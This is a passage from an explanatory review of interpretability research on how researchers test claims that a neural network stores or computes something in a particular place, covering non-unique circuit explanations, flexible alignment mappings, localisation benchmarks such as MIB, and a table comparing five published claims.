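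They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent each step. They found 159 mappings that predicted the result of every intervention. Both algorithms had such mappings, so these tests couldn't show which algorithm the network used or where.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so it provides far less behaviour for distinguishing between explanations than a language task would. But the problem also appeared in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits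 that worked.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more general result about methods like distributed alignment search. If any invertible function is allowed in place of the usual rotation, then under fairly mild conditions any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

Each input usually produces a slightly different pattern of activations. A flexible enough function can identify the input from this pattern and map it to activations that produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The resulting match comes from the function, so it shows almost nothing about the network.

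Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, they trained flexible functions that matched a simple algorithm with 100% accuracy in language models with random weights. Rotations did well only in trained models, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

### Ways to narrow the choice

Researchers most often respond by limiting the complexity of the mapping, usually by requiring it to be linear, so that it can't solve the whole task itself. But some networks store information nonlinearly, and a linear mapping would miss it. Sutter and colleagues say that nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Even the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it too. A researcher can at least report how accuracy changes as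 the mapping becomes more complex, and run the same mappings on a random network.

Testing on new inputs also helps. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on names it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy was low. They proved that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn one from limited data and have it work on new inputs.

Several explanations may be equally simple, so preferring the simplest may still leave more than one. Méloux and colleagues found this when they preferred the smallest circuits. More varied interventions can rule out more explanations, since those that agree on one experiment may disagree on another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such interventions for networks with several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. If more than one explanation remains, it recommends that researchers report all of them,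 not just the one their method returned.

Some researchers think an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets them predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and point out that physicists use two different formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Prediction and control are enough for many purposes, but they are less satisfactory as support for a claim about location, because if several circuits can each do the job, a researcher may delete one and find that the ability remains.

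### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can check a localisation method directly if they already know where the model stores the information. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks that Chang, Thomason and Jia introduced in 2024 to test methods for locating memorised text in a model. In INJ, researchers train new text into a small, chosen set of weights and test whether a method can find those weights. In DEL, they use text that the model memorised in ordinary training. The true location is unknown, so they delete the neurons that a method selects and measure how much of the text the model forgets.

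Methods adapted from pruning did particularly well. But deleting the neurons they found often damaged the model's memory of other texts too, so those neurons contributed to the target text but often weren't specific to it. Good results on INJ, where researchers force text into a few weights, also don't guarantee good results on naturally memorised text, which may be more spread out.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) covers skills more than memorised text. Its four kinds of task are choosing the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the test data is private, and the private data for the name task uses names that don't appear in the public training or test data.

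One track is for methods that find circuits. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C recovers when the rest of the network N has activations from a different prompt:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference between the scores for two answers, and ∅ is the empty circuit. If m is 1 for the empty circuit, 5 for the full network and 4 for the circuit being tested, faithfulness is 0.75. A circuit that leaves out some harmful heads could reach m = 6 and a faithfulness of 1.25. That result is good if the aim is to find what helps the model, but bad if the aim is to explain everything the model does, so the benchmark has a separate score for each aim. It tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards, and combines the results, so researchers can't raise their score by choosing a convenient cutoff.

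For ordinary models, these scores measure how well a circuit reproduces behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues showed that several circuits may do that equally well. Mueller and colleagues therefore include a model they trained to contain a known circuit, so they can count how many of the right connections a method finds.

The other track tests whether a method can find a variable, such as the order of the names, and change it in the expected way. In the first results, distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. On the circuit track, the best methods estimated each component's effect on the output or trained a mask over the components.

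A competition later in 2025 improved on these results, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Combining several methods helped to find circuits, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. The largest gains in locating variables came from methods that use nonlinear functions. These gains may not reflect structure in the model, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible function can supply structure that the model lacks. The private test data offers some protection against this problem, and running the winning methods on random networks would offer more.

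### Five claims compared

The table applies the tests to five claims: that a fact is in the layer that ROME edits, that Othello-GPT's residual stream holds the board, that directions in TaxiGPT's residual stream mark the taxi's position, that a GRAM module holds its subject, and that the stable neurons in a robot's controller are a body model. "Untested" means the main studies behind the claim report no such test. Selectivity is between tiles in Othello-GPT and between subjects in GRAM.

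| Test | Fact edit | Othello-GPT | TaxiGPT | GRAM | Stable robot neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated target and size | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Partly |
| Matched control | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Partly |
| Removal | Partly | Untested | Passes | Passes | Partly |
| Transplant | Partly | Passes | Passes | Untested | Untested |
| Selectivity in both directions | Untested | Passes | Partly | Passes | Untested |
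| Unfamiliar inputs | Partly | Passes | Partly | Partly | Untested |
| New predictions | Fails | Passes | Passes | Partly | Partly |
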